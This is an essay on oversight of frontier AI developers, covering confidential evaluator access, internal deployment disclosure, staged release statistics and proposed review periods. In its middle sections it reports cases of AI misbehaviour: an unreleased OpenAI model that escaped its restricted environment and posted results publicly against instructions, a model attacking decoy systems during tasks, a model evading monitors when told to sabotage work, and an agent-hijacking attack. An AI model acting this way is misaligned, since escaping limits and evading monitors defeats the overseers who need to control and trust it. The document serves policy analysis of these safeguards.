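The added risk also depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 1,000 employees know it, the chance of a leak that year is 63.2%, and telling six evaluators raises it to 63.5%. If only 20 employees know it, telling six evaluators raises the chance from 2.0% to 2.6%, an increase of nearly a third. A company therefore has little reason to withhold from evaluators what most of its staff already know, but more reason to withhold a method that only 20 people know.

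### When secrecy hides mistakes

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy eventually weakens the countries that rely on it. Outside experts can't point out mistakes in a secret project, and insiders who disagree with its leaders can't call on those experts for support. Kantrowitz was most worried about "cherished" errors, which powerful people defend because correcting them would mean losing money or prestige. In open science, critics attack such errors in journals and at meetings, but he thought that in a secret project the side with more political strength wins. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which then get worse.

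Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a while. An open institution that becomes secret in an emergency still has its good habits, which could explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

His critics reply that he gave few examples, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious harm. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has worked in secret for decades and probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before academics did. The critics agree that secrecy has drawbacks but see no sign that they keep getting worse.

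They seem right that Kantrowitz didn't prove his claim about long-term decline. But an AI company can make a serious mistake without declining for thirty years. One false belief that people don't want to give up may be enough, such as the belief that a safeguard works when the chief executive has already praised it in public.

Secrecy can also keep facts from a government's own leaders. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay drawing on histories by David Rosenberg and McGeorge Bundy, describes how President Truman and his top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the US nuclear stockpile as it grew. In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to use nearly all its weapons in a first strike, although President Eisenhower opposed using nuclear weapons first. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute,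 found problems with this kind of strategy, but their criticism was easier to dismiss because the command did not disclose its intelligence capabilities.

The United States had good reason to hide the size of its stockpile from the Soviet Union, but not from its own president. According to the essay, anyone the government couldn't trust with the facts needed for planning should not have been a planner. The same applies to a company board that can reverse a release but doesn't see the test results. However, informing leaders doesn't guarantee that they will act. Eisenhower learned that the command's plans were excessive but commissioned no study of the lasting environmental damage they would cause.

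### Models at work before anyone outside knows

A company may use a model heavily in its own work for months before announcing that it exists. Stix and colleagues (2025) warned that such a model might exploit its access to weights and to the systems that train its successors, or pursue goals its developer did not intend. A few insiders could also misuse it without anyone outside noticing. Stix and colleagues proposed outside oversight and regular reports on internal models. Charnock and colleagues build on this work.

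Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes a more general argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later became a White House adviser. They wrote that deliberative regulation "is simply impossible" if the public and many experts don't know what companies are building. This is a strong objection to training advanced AI in secret, because by the time a company announces a model, it may already have used that model to build the next one.

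METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can miss. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff between August 12 and October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The models behind the acceleration included three unreleased ones that had finished training since July, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

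Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in a system card. METR got 1.9 on the company's own index of test scores because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small relative to METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the extra models ruled out a more comforting explanation that the public models had left open, namely that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

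Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

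That is a serious argument for withholding the methods, but the same redactions make it harder to judge whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. Based on the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, and the public can't see all the evidence behind the report. A regulator, or another independent person or body with access to the unredacted version, could settle that question without publishing the methods.

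Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers could disclose about internal models with less risk:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to released ones, how they score on a few public tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use.
- **Use:** what work they do, how long they run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
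- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what the company will do if a model behaves worryingly.

Developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would report test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what a company must disclose about the deployments themselves.

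Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues instead define internal deployment by whether the model does privileged work, such as research or training its successor. The second definition seems better, because a model that writes training code is no less dangerous to the company after the public gets access to it.

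Summaries would not remove every reason for a company to withhold information. A company might be embarrassed to admit that no human reviews most changes to its training process, and regulators would want to know this because it is embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully solve this problem.

### Who else could know

The table compares six ways to inform more people. The entries are generalisations, since the terms vary between companies.

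| Who learns more | What they see | Whom they answer to | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers under confidentiality terms | The model and selected documents | Their own organisation, within the developer's contract | Weaknesses, test methods, launch plans |
| Government institutes | The model and sometimes unpublished safeguards | Their government | Security holes that the company has not yet fixed |
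| Compliance reviewers | Policies and perhaps internal records, staff and systems | The company that hires them, and any professional body | Security arrangements and internal documents |
| Evaluators inside the company | Much of what its own risk staff see | Their own organisation, within the access agreement | Research methods and plans for unreleased models |
| Staff with a protected way to report | Whatever they see at work | Their employer | Anything they know, if the report goes astray |
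| Readers of a decision record published later | The reasons, votes and objections, with secrets removed | Nobody | Anything the company failed to remove |

Reviewers under confidentiality terms can tell the public whether a company's redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It saw the unredacted report and judged that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that they were justified on balance. According to METR, Anthropic also supplied an internal review by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. METR saw much more than the public could, but Anthropic chose the material. Even a good reviewer might miss something if a company selected the evidence dishonestly.

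Government institutes have skills that companies may lack. The US institute now called CAISI got access to major models before and after release through its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. It later got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security holes in the product. CAISI first thought OpenAI's protections made the holes harmless, but an attack that combined the holes with a trick for hijacking the agent worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI had found a danger that OpenAI missed, but publishing it before OpenAI could fix it would have helped criminals.

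A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. In the most modest version Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place, so nobody would learn much. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts examine records and systems and interview staff every year. The company publishes a summary, gives important stakeholders the details, and delays certain actions if it has broken its framework in a key area. To limit leaks, the company can log which files reviewers open and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

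Some employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers, though others may censor themselves. Homewood and colleagues suggest letting staff read a lightly redacted version of the findings under a confidentiality agreement. More employees would then be informed without the company having to tell competitors anything.

Staff who report problems already know the secrets involved, so protecting them doesn't require showing secrets to anyone new, at least at first. In May 2024, OpenAI removed contract terms that had required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Fear of dismissal can still keep employees quiet, so they also need somewhere to report a problem besides their manager and the press, such as a board committee or regulator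 that can read confidential evidence and act on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks.

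METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are better than those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier project with several companies. Each company could withdraw partway through and could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

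The November report on Anthropic's speed doesn't show whether the new October terms work. It came out three weeks after Anthropic announced them, but McCandlish said it was part of a separate project that had begun much earlier. A better test will be whether METR can publish an unwelcome finding under those terms, with enough evidence for readers to judge it.

Even in a short stay, one or two outsiders with good access can find weaknesses that a large company has missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system during a similar three-week test.

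Bank examiners have an advantage over METR because a bank can't choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic selects its evaluators and could decline to renew an arrangement with a critical one. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Wanting to keep that access could still make METR cautious. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs permission to publish.

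OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to match Anthropic. Sam Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since access based on what an evaluation needs is narrower than an employee's. But OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said embedded evaluations would follow in the longer term.

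The detailed terms are also more restrictive about publishing what employees tell Apollo. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but could also keep a true warning out of the reports if the only evidence is what an employee said.

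### Safety cases and decision records

Evaluators and directors can check a company's reasoning more easily if somebody writes it down as a safety case. A safety case should state exactly what the company claims, which version of the model the claim covers, and for what use. It should break the claim into parts that someone could show to be false, and give the evidence and assumptions for each.

Apollo's work at OpenAI gives an example of such parts. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded the model for covertly working against its developers, whether tough tests can make it do so, whether it has tried to during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If the third answer relies on monitoring logs, a good safety case would point out that it depends on the fourth, because the logs could miss attempts if the monitors are weak.

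It should also include the best objections from someone who didn't write it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that roughly this had happened at Anthropic.

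METR reached its view after reading a draft of an internal review and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reader with only the published report would have found it harder to judge how weak the survey was.

A safety case can be excellent even if the executives never read it, so the company also needs a decision record. It should include:

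- the model version and the exact step the company approved, such as internal use or release to ten partners;
- who made the decision, who advised, and who could have stopped it;
- which evidence each of them received, and when;
- how many days evaluators could run the model, and what changed after they finished;
- every serious objection, with the name or role of the person who raised it and the reply;
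- what the company would have to learn to stop or reverse the deployment, and who would act.

The company should complete the record before deployment and give a copy to the board or a regulator that same day. If it wrote the record only after seeing how the model behaved, it could leave out the objections that turned out to be right. The company could publish a redacted version later, once newer models have made the technical details less valuable.

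## What does releasing a model in stages add?

Even a long review by many people can miss a rare harm. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every million uses. Reviewers who run it 10,000 times have a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If the company then releases the model to everyone and people use it a billion times a day, the harm will happen about 1,000 times on the first day.

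In a staged release, the company widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or withdraw. If a small group first uses the same model three million times, the harm has a 95% chance of occurring at least once and occurs three times on average. These harms still matter, but the company can learn from them before it exposes everyone else.

Staging also limits the damage while the company works out what went wrong. At a billion uses a day, this harm occurs every 86 seconds, so if the company takes a day to notice it and withdraw the model, it will occur about 1,000 more times. At a million uses a day, it will occur about once more in that time.

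Releasing an update in stages can limit the damage from a fault that checks miss. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world after a bug in its automatic checker let the file through. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent small data updates like this one to everyone at once. If 1% of those machines had received the update an hour or two before the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

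CrowdStrike's fault was easy to catch because the computers crashed almost immediately. An AI model can cause harm that is much rarer and harder to notice, so people may see no problems in the first stage of a release even if the model is dangerous.

### How much a quiet first stage proves

After a stage without harm, a company can estimate how common the harm could still be. If the harm occurs at a rate *r* per use, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* uses without harm, the company can be 95% confident that

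*r* < 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows how many harms a day could still occur at a billion uses a day.

| Uses without harm | Highest likely rate | Possible harms a day after general release |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 30 |
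| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

If a company sees no harms in one stage and the next stage has ten times as many uses, it should allow for up to 30 harms in that next stage, or up to 3,000 if there are 1,000 times as many uses. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero, but they show why a company shouldn't jump from a small trial to the whole public.

The rule also assumes that the company notices every harm. If it notices only one in ten, three million uses with no noticed harm show that the rate is below one in 100,000, not one in a million.

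A company can get some of this evidence before anyone uses the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last reply in past conversations with an older model, then used software to label the results. It estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. This method works well for ordinary chats that resemble earlier ones, though OpenAI warns that the labels may be less precise for rare behaviour. For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in them could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

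### When the rule fails

The rule of three works only if later uses resemble earlier ones, but attackers deliberately use the model differently. Fifty trusted companies could use a model for months without anyone trying to misuse it, and general release would then bring in people who try persistently. If one attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports results for attackers with different numbers of attempts, and counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of them. The rate of harm can also rise suddenly once an attacker shares a method that works.

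Adding users makes a stage more likely to reveal rare harms, but it doesn't make delayed harms appear sooner. If a model writes code with a hidden weakness and criminals find it eight months later, a two-month stage will end before the harm occurs, however many people take part.

If a single occurrence of a harm would be a disaster, a company can't wait to count occurrences. It has to treat a near miss, such as an attack that the safeguards blocked only at the last step, as a reason to stop. A small first stage also gives little protection against such a harm, because one user may be enough to cause it.

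### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known among AI developers in 2019 with its text-generating model GPT-2. In February it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it could delay the larger versions but could not recall any version it had already released.

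In 2026 the leading American companies staged access by user instead. They kept the weights to themselves and let more people send requests to the model over time.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic first gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers got similar models.

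According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, and repairs had become the bottleneck. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. No test of the model alone could have revealed this bottleneck, because it depended on how many people were available to repair other organisations' software.

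In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed, and criticised Anthropic for asking outsiders to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already explained that most reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before disclosure. But an independent security firm could have checked the totals without revealing the flaws.

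On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which were largely missing from the first group.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that in the general release, the public gets models called Fable, with safeguards that block or limit them in risky areas, while vetted organisations get Mythos. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic can let millions of people use it for ordinary work while still deciding who may use its most dangerous abilities. Since October 6, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access.

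Access to Mythos was also reversible. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 after a US government directive, apologised to customers for the disruption, and later restored access for some American organisations.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the US government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported a stricter rule, under which the government had to approve each customer first.

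OpenAI first gave the model to twenty approved partners, partly to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. It released the model generally 13 days later, on July 9. Partners can discover that kind of problem in that time, but their use is a poor test of whether the safeguards stop people determined to get past them.

Some behaviour also appears only in unusual conditions. After the Hugging Face break-in that July, OpenAI added decoy targets to very hard cybersecurity tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. The model was already on general release by then. A longer preview might not have revealed this behaviour either, unless a partner had happened to set similar tasks.

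OpenAI had more warning with Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 3, 27 days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

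Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got the model first so that they could address vulnerabilities. A head start of a few days is short if a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix, as one did with Mythos. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. That restriction probably protected the public more than the order in which customers got the model.

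Google also restricted initial access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

### A pause inside OpenAI

The best evidence that a first stage can catch what tests miss comes from an unreleased model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. Some OpenAI staff had monitored access to it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that the model had failed in ways its tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got out of its restricted environment and posted its results on a public site, although its instructions were to share them only inside the company.

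OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks and built a monitor that checks the whole course of the work instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

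This is OpenAI's own account, and a small set of repeated tasks can't prove that the repair works in general. But OpenAI learned about the failures while the model had few users, and it could switch the model off. The public post could not be undone, because other researchers had seen the results before OpenAI closed it, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited them. This leak did no obvious damage, but a leaked attack method would have been just as hard to take back.

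OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an August 2026 post, that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as they become more capable. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted access for a while before letting more of its staff use the model for coding. It used what it learned internally to shape the monitoring it later applied to customers. OpenAI wrote that one of its precautions, securing its research environments, had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

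Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to sabotage a task, and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These results came mostly from tests that asked the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that Astra does so in ordinary use. But if monitors miss more, a stage in which they detect no problems is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

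### Who benefits from going first

Staged access gives some organisations a powerful tool before their competitors. Several Glasswing launch partners were among the richest companies in the world. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a developer in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* asked how to get early access "without being a f500 or famous person". The company releasing the model also has an interest in who gets early access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considers cyber defence sales a critical source of revenue, so the early partners it chooses can also be customers.

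This objection is a good one against how companies choose who gets early access, but a weaker one against staging itself. Using the model first can help a company that maintains an operating system protect hundreds of millions of people, while a bank that uses it to write better trading software protects nobody. Developers could publish their selection criteria and restrict early access to the work that justifies it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing, and that arrangement would also remove some of the conflict of interest.

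Excluding people from early access does harm even when the selection is fair. OpenAI objected that the government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them, and said the process should not become the default. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access by June.

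### Stages that can't go backwards

Staging helps much less once the weights are public or stolen. A developer can still test a model in stages before publishing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but it should treat publication as a new decision. Even a million uses of the hosted model without incident provide little evidence about what people will do after they remove its safeguards.

Competitors can also release similar models while a developer is still restricting access to its own. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. If that happens, a restricted stage mainly gives defenders limited time to prepare, and each extra month helps less if defenders aren't using it to repair their systems.

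Customer pressure can make a stage hard to reverse in practice. When OpenAI gave some businesses access to Astra first, many ChatGPT subscribers were left waiting. The design company ZURB reported that Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", and that a manager offered users of OpenAI's coding tool compensation for every day without access. OpenAI had also promised paying customers access within days, before it could know what the first organisations would find. Holding back a model before its launch, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is easier than stopping halfway through a release that customers have read about.

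### When to open the next stage

A company should set the conditions for the next stage before the current one starts, and move on only when the model meets them. Otherwise it is likely to continue unless someone proves that it shouldn't. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's description of its own approach favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Thiokol's engineers faced the same demand for proof of danger the evening before the *Challenger* launch.

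The conditions for expanding access should depend on how people have used the model rather than how many days have passed. Suppose that three million uses have produced no known harm and that the company notices half of all harms. The true rate could be as high as two harms per million uses. At that rate, ten million uses a day would cause 20 harms a day, while one million would cause two. The company can estimate the share of harms it notices by having staff plant harmful sessions and counting how many the monitors catch.

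A developer releasing a model in stages should invite skilled attackers into each stage, since trusted partners won't supply them. Whoever finds a fault should test the repair on the version that the next group will use. Someone without a sales target should decide whether the evidence is good enough. The developer also needs someone on duty at all hours who can withdraw access.

Some conditions for wider release may concern the outside world more than the model. Before the general release of a model that is very good at finding security flaws, a developer could require that maintainers have fixed most of the serious flaws already found with it and reported to them. In May 2026, they had fixed 14% of those found with Mythos, and a criminal with the same model could have tried to exploit the other 86%. Anthropic was still probably right to give water and power companies access without waiting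 for more fixes, because they needed the time to repair their own systems.

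## What minimum review periods have been proposed or adopted, and would they work?

A developer that releases a model in stages can still rush each stage. A minimum review period would set in advance the least time reviewers get, so that a company couldn't cut the review short when a conference or a rival's launch approached. By December 2026, governments and company leaders had proposed or adopted periods ranging from 14 to 90 days, but few of these are minimums. Two of the best known, both American, are "up to 30 days", which a company could satisfy by handing over its model two days before release.

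| Scheme | What triggers it | When the period runs | Who reviews | What they see | Can they extend or block? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice: at least 20 working days for most serious risks | A general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Before the model goes on the EU market | The developer and, unless it is exempt, independent evaluators | The model, with access appropriate to the risk | Evaluators can't | Companies choose whether to sign, but the law behind the code is binding |
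| US executive order: up to 30 days | The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates the model | Before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | The model, under confidentiality terms | The order gives no power to do either | No |
| Hassabis's proposal: up to 30 days | The model passes thresholds on a set of benchmarks | Before release | A new standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The model | At first no; later, a model that fails couldn't enter the US market | At first no |
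| Amodei's proposal: 60 to 90 days | The model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Before the model helps improve future models | The wait itself needs no reviewer | Not applicable | An agency could extend the wait | It would be, if Congress passed it |
| Anthropic's wait: 14 days | The model advances the frontier | After training, before the model helps improve future models | Anthropic | Everything Anthropic has | Anthropic can extend it | No |
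| California and New York laws: no fixed period | A large developer's frontier model | – | The developer | Its own tests | – | Yes, but not as to length |

### Twenty working days in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a real minimum. It treats at least 20 working days (about four weeks) as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, the EU's term for dangers that could spread widely through society. That wording lets a company argue that its model is an exception. But signing the code is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so a company that signed it and gave evaluators only three days would have to explain why.

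According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the code must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is similarly safe to another that already complies or the company can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable, since there may be no qualified evaluators available, but it means that a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside review instead of a later launch.

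The law firm BCLP notes that a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market. The signatory does not have to wait for approval, and the EU's main power comes after the model is on the market. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission evaluates models with help from independent experts and conducts proceedings that can end in a fine.

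The code is more demanding about who does what. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. Amazon's published rule doesn't require this separation. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but they don't have to collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it. A company could therefore assemble its account of a decision after the model had done harm.

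Evaluators have started to set terms too. SecureBio co-wrote and adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators to which it belongs. Following the standard's rule on sufficient access and resources, SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy. But the standard binds only the evaluators who adopt it, and a developer that dislikes their terms can look for other evaluators.

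### Thirty days in the United States

The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model. An earlier draft gave it 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also mentions an earlier outline with 90 days. Trump had planned to sign the draft on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard from tech leaders and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

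*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed officials to create a classified test of how good models are at hacking and use it to set a threshold. The director of the NSA would decide which models had crossed it. The developers of those models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order expressly avoids requiring a licence or permission.

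The government finished the detailed framework on August 1 and showed it to a selected group of companies. It wouldn't tell the public what the framework contained, who had seen it or when it would apply, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Stan's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for it to be published. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

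The government can publish its review procedure while keeping the test itself secret. There are good reasons to keep the test secret, since developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that officials have long published technical thresholds for export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review their models. She also wants the government to publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

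Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different reviewer in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates itself under federal supervision. The new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would probably provide most of its money. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, models would have to pass it to enter the US market.

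Fortune (2026) described Hassabis's proposal as testing "at least 30 days" before release, which would be a stronger rule than the one he wrote. Under his version, a thorough review could take the whole month, but a company could also give reviewers only a weekend. His second stage matters more because the model would have to pass. A company would then have a reason to hand it over early, since a late start would put the launch at risk.

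### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that before releasing a new model, a company could use it to help build a better one, which would then help build another, until people no longer understood or controlled the process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a law that would include limits on this kind of self-improvement. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

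The 60-to-90-day wait restricts one internal use of the model, so it is not a pre-deployment review period in the usual sense. By itself, it wouldn't stop the company from selling the model to the public during that time. Amodei proposes separate rules for testing models and for letting the government block dangerous ones. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency to have the power to stop releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary review.

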